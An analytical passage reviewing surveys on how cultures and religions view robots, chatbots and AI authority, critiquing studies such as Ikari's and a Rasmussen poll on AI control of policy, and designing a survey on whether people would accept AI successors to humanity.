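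Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable, by 0.54 standard deviations. That is a medium-sized difference.

Animism can't explain the difference between Japan and the United States in the way Kitano's argument suggests, because the two countries had almost the same average animism scores. They also did not differ in exposure to robots and stories about robots. However, the researchers left questions about divinity in nature out of the animism scale because those were too closely tied to Shinto. This made the scale fairer to Americans but a poorer test of whether Shinto matters.

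What did differ was how animism related to concern for robots:

| Change in concern for robots, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Animism | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | close to zero |

The figures for religious belief come from a separate model. All the figures are adjusted for age, gender, education, empathy and experience with robots. Ikari and colleagues describe the Japanese figure for anthropocentrism as negative but print it as 0.06. A value of −0.06 fits better with the between-country difference they report elsewhere, and either value is small.

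People in Japan with stronger animist beliefs cared more about robots, as Kitano would expect. But most of the national gap would remain without this link. Among people one standard deviation below their country's average in animism, the gap would shrink from 0.54 to roughly 0.3.

Anthropocentrism can explain only a small part of the national difference, though Ikari and colleagues call it the main driver. Americans scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, judging by the published test statistic. Multiplying this by the American slope of 0.22 gives 0.07, or about a seventh of the gap, and the much flatter Japanese slope would give even less.

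One possible explanation is that Japanese participants judge bad behavior more strictly in general. A person can object to shooting at a robot because it is vandalism, or because decent people don't do such things. The researchers controlled for empathy, which was higher among Americans, but did not ask how wrong it is to mistreat a human or damage a bicycle. If Japanese participants judged those acts more harshly too, the result would have little to do with robots.

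Careless answers could explain another part of the gap. After the survey company's checks, the researchers removed 11% of the remaining Americans and 2% of the remaining Japanese, for reasons that included nonsense answers. Suppose careful people in both countries average 6 on the scale, but 10% of the Americans and 2% of the Japanese left in the sample answer at random and average 4. The American average would fall to 5.8 and the Japanese average to 5.96. With a standard deviation of 1.5, this would create a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations, a fifth of the observed gap.

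### Looking forward to a chat with an AI

In *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology, 2025), Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine report two studies with 1,659 participants in total (Setionago, 2025, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*). Participants said how much they would enjoy a hypothetical conversation with a chatbot and how they would feel about someone else forming a social connection with one. The researchers also measured anthropomorphism, which is the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to non-human things, and exposure to advanced technology.

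- The first study covered 675 students in Canada. Those of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable than those of European descent about other people bonding with a chatbot. East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy a conversation more than those born there.
- The second covered 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese participants had more positive attitudes than Americans toward conversations between people and chatbots.

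The difference by birthplace suggests that upbringing matters more than ancestry. But students who have moved to a new country may also be lonelier, or glad to practice English with a patient partner. If the second sample was split evenly, it was large enough to reliably detect gaps as small as about 0.2 standard deviations, so "more positive" may mean only slightly more positive.

As with trust in robot assistants, the result is evidence about attitudes toward machines in particular only if the gap is larger for a chatbot than for a human partner.

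Folk and colleagues see anthropomorphism as a key factor. Chinese participants anthropomorphized technology the most, followed by the Japanese and then the Americans, which the researchers consider consistent with the influence of historically animist religions. But explanations that rely on Shinto have trouble accounting for the Chinese result, since China has no Shinto and its government has promoted atheism for decades. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports a similar gap between Chinese and American participants and also attributes it to animism, citing earlier research.

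The Japanese–American difference is also hard to reconcile with Ikari's study, in which Japanese and American respondents scored about the same on anthropomorphism. Its questions covered nature too, including whether the ocean has consciousness. If Japanese people anthropomorphize technology more than Americans do, but not oceans, then advertising, product design or habit would be a more plausible explanation than an ancient belief in nature spirits.

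### What a mediation test can show

Researchers usually test a claim like Folk's with a mediation analysis. It splits the gap between two groups into a part that runs through some third characteristic, the mediator, and a part that does not:

*total gap = direct part + (a × b)*

Here *a* is how much more the East Asian group anthropomorphizes, and *b* is how much expected enjoyment rises with each point of anthropomorphism within a group. Suppose the East Asian group expects 0.50 points more enjoyment on a seven-point scale, *a* is 0.60 points, and *b* is 0.40 points. The part of the enjoyment gap associated with anthropomorphism is then 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 points, or about half.

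That would show the numbers fit the explanation. If *a* or *b* were zero, the explanation would fail, as the animist one did in Ikari's data, where the two countries had the same average.

But the numbers would also fit the reverse explanation, that people who enjoy chatbots may come to think of them as more human. If individual answers to the two questions vary equally within each group, the slope is 0.40 in this direction too, and enjoyment "explains" 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the 0.60-point gap in anthropomorphism. Since both analyses work, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

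A third factor could also produce the pattern. Agreement bias would do so if it were more common in one country, and loneliness might too.

Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment that gives a random half of the participants in each country a chatbot with a name and a personality, and the other half a plain one. If the humanlike version raised enjoyment, anthropomorphism would probably be a cause. The experiment wouldn't explain why people in one country anthropomorphize more, and religion would still be one of several possible explanations.

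Exposure did not fully account for the differences in Folk's studies, according to Setionago. Participants in the two countries in Ikari's study reported equal exposure, so it can't explain the gap there either, unless the Japanese participants undercounted theirs. Ikari and colleagues suggest they might have, because characters such as Doraemon, a robot cat from a manga, behave so much like people that readers may forget they are robots.

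### Stories, jobs and government money

Joi Ito's MIT Media Lab essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* gives a popular version of the fiction explanation. Ito grew up with robot heroes and notes that the city of Niiza registered one of them, Astro Boy, as a resident. Ikari's exposure score counts against the idea that Japanese people see more robots in the media, but it does not measure whether those robots are friendly. A better test would compare people within Japan, or look at Western children raised on the same cartoons. Even then, people who already like robots may choose to watch more of them.

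The labor explanation has a longer history. Miyanaga, in *Popularity of Robots in Japan*, reports that scholars had explained the country's rapid adoption of factory robots mainly by working conditions. Kureha mentions one such condition, lifetime employment. A welder whose company will keep him until he retires has little to fear from a welding robot, whether or not he believes in spirits. If that is right, Japanese workers without secure jobs should be more hostile to robots. Kureha warns that future robots may meet resistance as lifetime employment breaks down.

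A shortage of workers could also make people welcome robots, but it doesn't predict opinions of AI well across countries. South Korea, which has an extremely low birth rate, was the least concerned about AI in Pew's 25-country survey. But Italy, which is aging nearly as fast as Japan, was among the most concerned.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson puts more weight on promotion. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, she criticizes press releases and publicity videos that make real robots look as agile and versatile as those in science fiction. One of her cases is Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan. *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) reports that the plan promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. The plan envisions robots living with families and taking over housework and care. According to The Japan Society's review of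 her book, Robertson argues that this uses new machines to preserve an old social order. Elsewhere she calls the approach "retro-tech".

Kureha describes how a Japanese city entered Paro, a robotic seal, in a family register that names its inventor as its father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have their own register unless they become citizens. Robertson connects the enthusiasm for robots with reluctance to admit immigrants. A person who says she would prefer a robot caregiver might therefore be expressing a view about foreigners rather than machines.

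In a comparison that MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho published in 2009, Japanese professors spoke slightly more warmly of robots than American professors did, but the two groups had the same automatic associations. Promotion could also explain this pattern. Kureha suggests that social pressure to be positive about robots may be greater in Japan. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, likewise describes how the state, industry, media and academics spread a story about care robots that often overlooks the people expected to use them.

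The documents and publicity Robertson cites show what officials wanted people to think, but not whether they persuaded anyone. A government may also promote robots because voters already like them. Ikari and colleagues accept that promotion may have contributed to Japan's higher concern for robots, but point out that it can't explain why anthropocentric Americans care less about robots than other Americans do. Gygi objects that Robertson's earlier articles repeatedly attributed Japanese views of robots to Shinto, with too little evidence that Shinto belief had survived unchanged.

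Japan's new spending on AI offers a chance to test her argument. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* reports that Japan's economy ministry decided to quadruple its investment in AI to $8 billion, including about $2.5 billion for AI in robots. If promotion shapes opinion, surveys that repeat the same questions should find warmer attitudes after the publicity arrives, especially among people who saw it. The test would need to include other countries, since China and the United States are also racing to build humanoids.

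### Do these traditions make human extinction less bad?

Bing Song, who led the Berggruen Institute's China Center, argued in a 2020 essay in Noema magazine that Chinese thinkers have been less worried than Western ones that AI could threaten human existence. She attributed this partly to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas that place humans within a larger, constantly changing order instead of above it.

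That claim about intellectuals may be true, but ordinary people in China show little sign of sharing their attitude. In the small survey by Coleman and colleagues, about seven in ten Chinese respondents called human extinction bad, the same as in the United States.

The classical texts don't clearly support indifference either. In Confucian thought, humans form a triad with heaven and earth, and have a role in it that neither of the others can fill. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, taught that the worst way to fail one's parents is to have no descendants. Human extinction would leave every family without descendants. Mencius also reports that Confucius wished the same fate on whoever first made human figures to bury with the dead. A Confucian could still argue that an artificial mind might count as a descendant if it honored its makers, but that would be a modern extension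 of the tradition.

Daoism comes closer. In the *Zhuangzi*, a man visits a dying friend and wonders aloud whether nature will turn the friend into a rat's liver or an insect's arm. The friend replies that it would be presumptuous to insist on being human again. If no one should cling to human form, perhaps humanity shouldn't either. But the passage is about facing a death that nobody can prevent, and someone who accepts the inevitable can still try to avoid a catastrophe. The book also offers little support for enthusiasm about machines. In another story, an old gardener refuses a labor-saving device for drawing water because he thinks machines give people machine-like hearts.

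Buddhist scriptures describe worlds that form and perish over immense periods. They also teach rebirth, so the death of every human would not end anyone's stream of consciousness, and beings could be reborn elsewhere. This gives Buddhists a reason to find extinction less final than a secular person would. But Buddhism also teaches that human birth is rare. The Buddha compared it to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, would put its head through a floating yoke. Human birth is considered precious because it offers an unusually good chance of enlightenment, which human extinction would take away.

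The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have the potential to become buddhas, and the Dalai Lama has said that a computer might one day host a stream of consciousness. On those assumptions, a Buddhist could regard some artificial minds as worthy companions on the path to enlightenment, and perhaps as successors if humans were already gone, but it wouldn't follow that humans should make way for them.

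Shinto has no creed, but its oldest surviving chronicle, the *Kojiki*, takes the continuation of human life for granted. When the goddess Izanami threatens to kill a thousand people a day, her husband Izanagi answers that he will have 1,500 born. In Kitano's version of animism, a robot has a spiritual identity only through its owner and only while the owner uses it, so a robot that outlived humanity would no longer have a spirit that could inherit anything.

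## Judging whether any group would accept AI successors

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking people in several countries whether they would accept AI in humanity's place. Even within a single country, nobody seems to have asked this directly and compared the answers by religion, politics, age or gender. Anyone who claims that one group is more open to AI successors is therefore relying on answers to other questions.

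### The nearest questions

The physicist Max Tegmark may have come closest to measuring whether people would accept AI successors. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. Respondents said who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of 12 possible futures they preferred. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the 12 futures. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people living under it think this is a good thing. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and humans come to see the AIs as worthy offspring.

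The respondents were volunteers, many of whom had presumably come across the book or the institute that hosted the survey. The survey page was available in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian, but volunteers who answer in Japanese don't necessarily represent Japan's population. People's favorite future also doesn't show which others they would accept. Someone could prefer a world shared by humans and machines and still find "Descendants" tolerable.

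In their 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues included a question about the universe, adapted from a tweet, with "one without humans" among the answers. That answer doesn't mention AI, so people who chose it may have been picturing a world of animals and plants. The researchers tested the effects of religion, politics, age and gender only on eight combined scores, none of which includes this question. They also found general opposition to mind uploading, so a future of uploaded posthumans might be unpopular.

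*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports how 1,100 members of the public and 119 AI experts rated the value of things AI might do within ten years, including that it "destroys humanity". That item is unusually close to asking how bad extinction by AI would be. But the study compares experts with the public, not countries or faiths. The item also doesn't specify what comes after humanity, so even Ines, the enthusiast for AI successors, might give it the worst possible rating.

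In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top-rated reasons not to develop advanced AI. That suggests most Americans don't want AI successors, although some respondents may have been thinking of being replaced at work. The institute's summary doesn't compare groups on this question.

### Where the chain of inference can break

Popular claims often rely on a chain of inferences, each of which can fail: people in some country like robots, so they will bond with chatbots, so they will care how AIs are treated, so they will accept AI authority, so they would accept being replaced by AIs.

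Whether people like robots may not predict whether they will bond with a chatbot. A biologist may like the robot that fills her test tubes because it never talks to her, while someone who dislikes robots may talk to a chatbot every night because he is lonely.

**From bonding to moral concern.** People can enjoy a chatbot's company and still think of it as a service. They can also treat machines kindly without believing that machines have interests. PRISM's *Lucius Caviola*, a summary of an interview with the psychologist, reports that people refuse to "harm" AI in economic games even when they explicitly believe it isn't conscious.

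**From moral concern to authority**

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites AIMS survey figures showing that 71% of Americans think sentient AIs deserve respect and 85% think AIs should remain subservient to humans. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 56% must hold both views, as people often do about animals.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked 589 Americans how acceptable it was to use or treat AI in 100 different ways. Respondents rated thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable, but they also accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. These judgments need not conflict, though the researchers call them a paradox. Saying thank you takes no effort and may be a habit, and people may not believe the AI's claim.

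The study can't show whether groups differ on this. Each person rated 12 of the 50 items in either the personal or the organizational half of the list, so only about 70 people rated any one item.

Accepting an AI's authority does not imply accepting replacement by AI. Most people who would let an AI govern presumably expect humans to still be there and to be governed well. Ruth's pastor or Martin's union, for example, might support an AI judge because they think it would treat people more fairly.

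A similar mistake is to treat a lack of concern as acceptance. In the Verasight poll, 25% of American adults were not at all concerned about AI dominating humans. Some may not mind the idea, but others probably think it will never happen.

Even if some people took every step, a large difference at the start of the chain could nearly disappear by the end. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another like robots, and that half of the people who reach each step go on to the next. After four steps, 3.8% in the first country and 2.5% in the second would accept replacement, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 1.3.

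Some people might also accept replacement without taking any of the earlier steps. Martin's neighbor, who thinks the earth would be better off without us, may dislike robots and never use a chatbot, but still not object if only machines remained.

### What 41% of young voters supported

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a late-2025 survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. The pollsters asked whether, if AI continues to improve, respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give "an advanced AI system the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of those surveyed, 41% supported the proposal, 49% opposed it, and 10% were not sure.

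Before asking the question, the pollsters told respondents that advances in AI had led some people to suggest giving it a more influential role in society, and that many Americans were unhappy with government officials, agencies and politicians. Both statements make the proposal sound more reasonable, and the pollsters offered no argument against it.

The Heartland Institute, which The Washington Times (2025) calls a "free market" organization, sponsored the poll, and Rasmussen Reports also names StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. Donald Kendal of Heartland saw the result as a sign of an "AI strong man mentality" among young people disillusioned with traditional institutions. The sponsor's views are a reason to read the poll's wording closely, though they don't make the poll wrong.

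Some retellings also broadened the claim. 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds* refers to "young adults", but the pollsters counted only likely voters.

The breakdown by group would surprise anyone who expects conservative and religious people to reject AI:

| Likely voters under 40 | Number | Support AI control of most policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
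| Conservative | 509 | 55% |
| Liberal | 446 | 28% |
| Republican | 449 | 46% |
| Democrat | 598 | 42% |
| Religion very important in daily life | 473 | 54% |
| Religion not at all important | 321 | 22% |
| Evangelical | 330 | 50% |
| Muslim | 54 | 66% |
| Atheist | 158 | 19% |
| Aged 25–29 | 359 | 53% |
| Aged 35–39 | 374 | 27% |

The interval for the gap between conservatives and liberals runs from about 21 to 33 points, so chance can't explain it. Careless answering might explain some of it. Of the 368 people who strongly approved of Donald Trump, 24% said they had voted for Kamala Harris a year earlier. Some may have changed their minds, but others may have picked the first answer each time. "Strongly approve" and Harris come first in the published results, as do "strongly support", "very important" and "evangelical". The first option in the ideology question was also "very conservative".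 Someone who always picked the first answer would therefore be counted as a devout conservative who supports being ruled by AI.

This could have only a limited effect. The 24% amounts to about 88 people. Even if all of them were careless, called themselves conservative and supported the proposal, removing them would lower conservative support only from 55% to about 46%. Support among liberals would still be 18 points lower, unless other kinds of careless answering also contributed to the gap.

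Kendal's explanation doesn't fit the breakdown well. Disillusionment is common: in the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll*, only 13% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said the country was headed in the right direction. But support for AI control was 57% among people who strongly approved of President Trump and 24% among those who strongly disapproved. If unhappiness with the government were the main cause, we would expect more support among those who disapproved, although Trump's supporters may still distrust lawmakers and federal agencies.

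Other surveys also cast doubt on whether Americans want AI in charge. Most of about 5,000 Americans surveyed by Pew did not want AI to make decisions about how to govern the country, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 15% would be willing to have an AI boss. There was also some earlier support for AI government in Europe, where a quarter of people surveyed preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

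None of these questions was about humanity ending. The Heartland poll also asked about letting an AI control the world's largest militaries, with the stated purpose of reducing war deaths, and 35% were in favor. Those respondents may have said yes because they want humans to live.

### Who advocates AI succession?

The most detailed recent account of the advocates is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York organized by Dan Faggella, the entrepreneur who wants a "worthy successor". Other attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

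Some guests hoped to improve humans with technology or merge them with AI, but a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was fine if humans didn't survive at all, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit.

Some advocates write about succession in almost religious terms. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, calls it a "meta-religion" based on "having faith" in the universe's drive toward greater intelligence. He has written that it has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be made of living tissue. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Samuel discusses how this vision borrows old ideas of salvation and transcendence. None of this shows which religion, if any, the advocates belong to. Shiller's case for replacement depends on how good the lives of artificial minds could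 be, and an atheist or a liberal Christian could accept it.

Their politics are equally hard to summarize. Vox reports links to the authoritarian right, partly because some wealthy technologists want to build cities or colonies outside the control of democratic governments, an idea of which Balaji Srinivasan, one of Verdon's investors, is a major supporter. But someone can want to escape a government without wanting humans to disappear. Vox includes Elon Musk among the colony builders, but also reports that he argued against Google co-founder Larry Page when Page said digital minds should take over. The investor Marc Andreessen named accelerationist thinkers among his "patron saints", but he may admire their enthusiasm for fast progress without sharing their views on human extinction.

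Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, and nobody has surveyed the movement, so we don't know what share of advocates are religious, conservative or American.

Even if we knew which groups most advocates of AI successors belong to, that would tell us little about those groups. If there were 1,000 committed advocates in the United States and 800 of them had no religion, most American successionists would be nonreligious. But the country has roughly 75 million nonreligious adults, so only about one in 94,000 would be an advocate. Vox says successionism is "not a fringe view". That may be true of its influence, since a few people at AI companies can affect what gets built, but it doesn't mean that many people hold the view.

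Quieter supporters may exist outside the technology industry, particularly if they think the view is taboo. Finding them would take a survey.

### Designing the missing survey

A good survey would describe a specific future and change one part of it at a time. Each respondent might read that the last human beings die in the year 2400, and that AIs then continue with a civilization of their own. The researchers would randomly vary three details:

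- How humans end: a volcanic eruption kills everyone, or people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children until the last person dies of old age.
- Whether the AIs are conscious: they can feel happiness and suffering, or they feel nothing.
- Whether they carry on human values: they still care about things like kindness, family and art, or they pursue unrelated goals.

This makes eight versions. The date stays the same, since people might otherwise prefer the slow ending only because their own children would be safe. The deaths come from an eruption because, if AIs killed everyone, respondents would be judging a murder, and few would believe that the killers shared human values.

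Two more versions should describe the same endings but with no AIs left behind. Without these versions, the researchers couldn't tell whether people accepted the successors or just didn't mind humanity ending. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction without mentioning AI, about three in ten did not call it bad. If 10% accepted a future with conscious AIs and 9% accepted the same future with nobody in it, the AIs would have made almost no difference.

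The researchers would then ask everyone whether this future is acceptable, unacceptable or neither, with "not sure" as a fourth option. They should also ask whether it would be better or worse than a future in which humans continue, because a person can accept something as a consolation without preferring it.

Some respondents may not believe that the AIs in the story are conscious. According to PRISM, people tend to deny consciousness even to perfect computer copies of human brains. If this denial were more common in Germany than in Japan, Germans could seem less willing to accept conscious successors when they actually didn't believe the AIs were conscious. Asking respondents whether the AIs in the story could really feel anything would reveal this. Respondents can also understand "human values" differently, since Ruth would want the AIs to worship God and Ines would not.

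It would also help to ask people for their reasons, since a Baptist and a socialist could both reject AI successors on unrelated grounds. *The memetics of AI successionism*, a piece on how these ideas spread, lists possible slogans against replacement. One is that nobody can guarantee AIs have souls, and another compares replacement to fascism.

#### Choosing countries and faiths

To separate the effect of religion from that of nationality, the researchers should include countries where several groups live side by side. Nigeria has many Christians and Muslims, India has Hindus and a large Muslim minority, and South Korea has Protestants, Catholics, Buddhists and a nonreligious majority. Adding the United States and Japan would let them test the popular claim about East Asia. The researchers could then compare Christians with their non-Christian neighbors and with Christians in other countries.

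#### How many people?

Suppose acceptance is 10% in one group and 15% in another. The researchers want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p₁* = 0.10 and *p₂* = 0.15,

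*n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680*

A study with 150 people per group, about the size of the US-China comparison, would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time.

The number rises quickly under realistic conditions:

- Careless answers: if 10% of respondents in both groups answer yes or no at random, measured acceptance becomes 14% and 18.5%. The gap is smaller and the answers vary more, so each group needs about 1,050 people.
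- Small faiths: Buddhists are about a sixth of South Korean adults. A representative sample would need about 4,100 people to include 680 of them, unless the researchers recruited extra Buddhists.
- Different reactions to AI: the claim about East Asia implies that adding AIs to the story should raise acceptance more in Japan than in the United States. Suppose half the respondents in each country read a version with AIs and half read one without. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two increases would take about 2,700 people per country, because the estimate combines four percentages, each from only half of a country's sample.

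A survey of five countries would need 13,500 people, plus more to allow for careless answers and small faiths. Pollsters have run larger surveys about AI, so this size is feasible. It would be harder to write a story that a farmer in Nigeria and an office worker in Osaka would understand in the same way.
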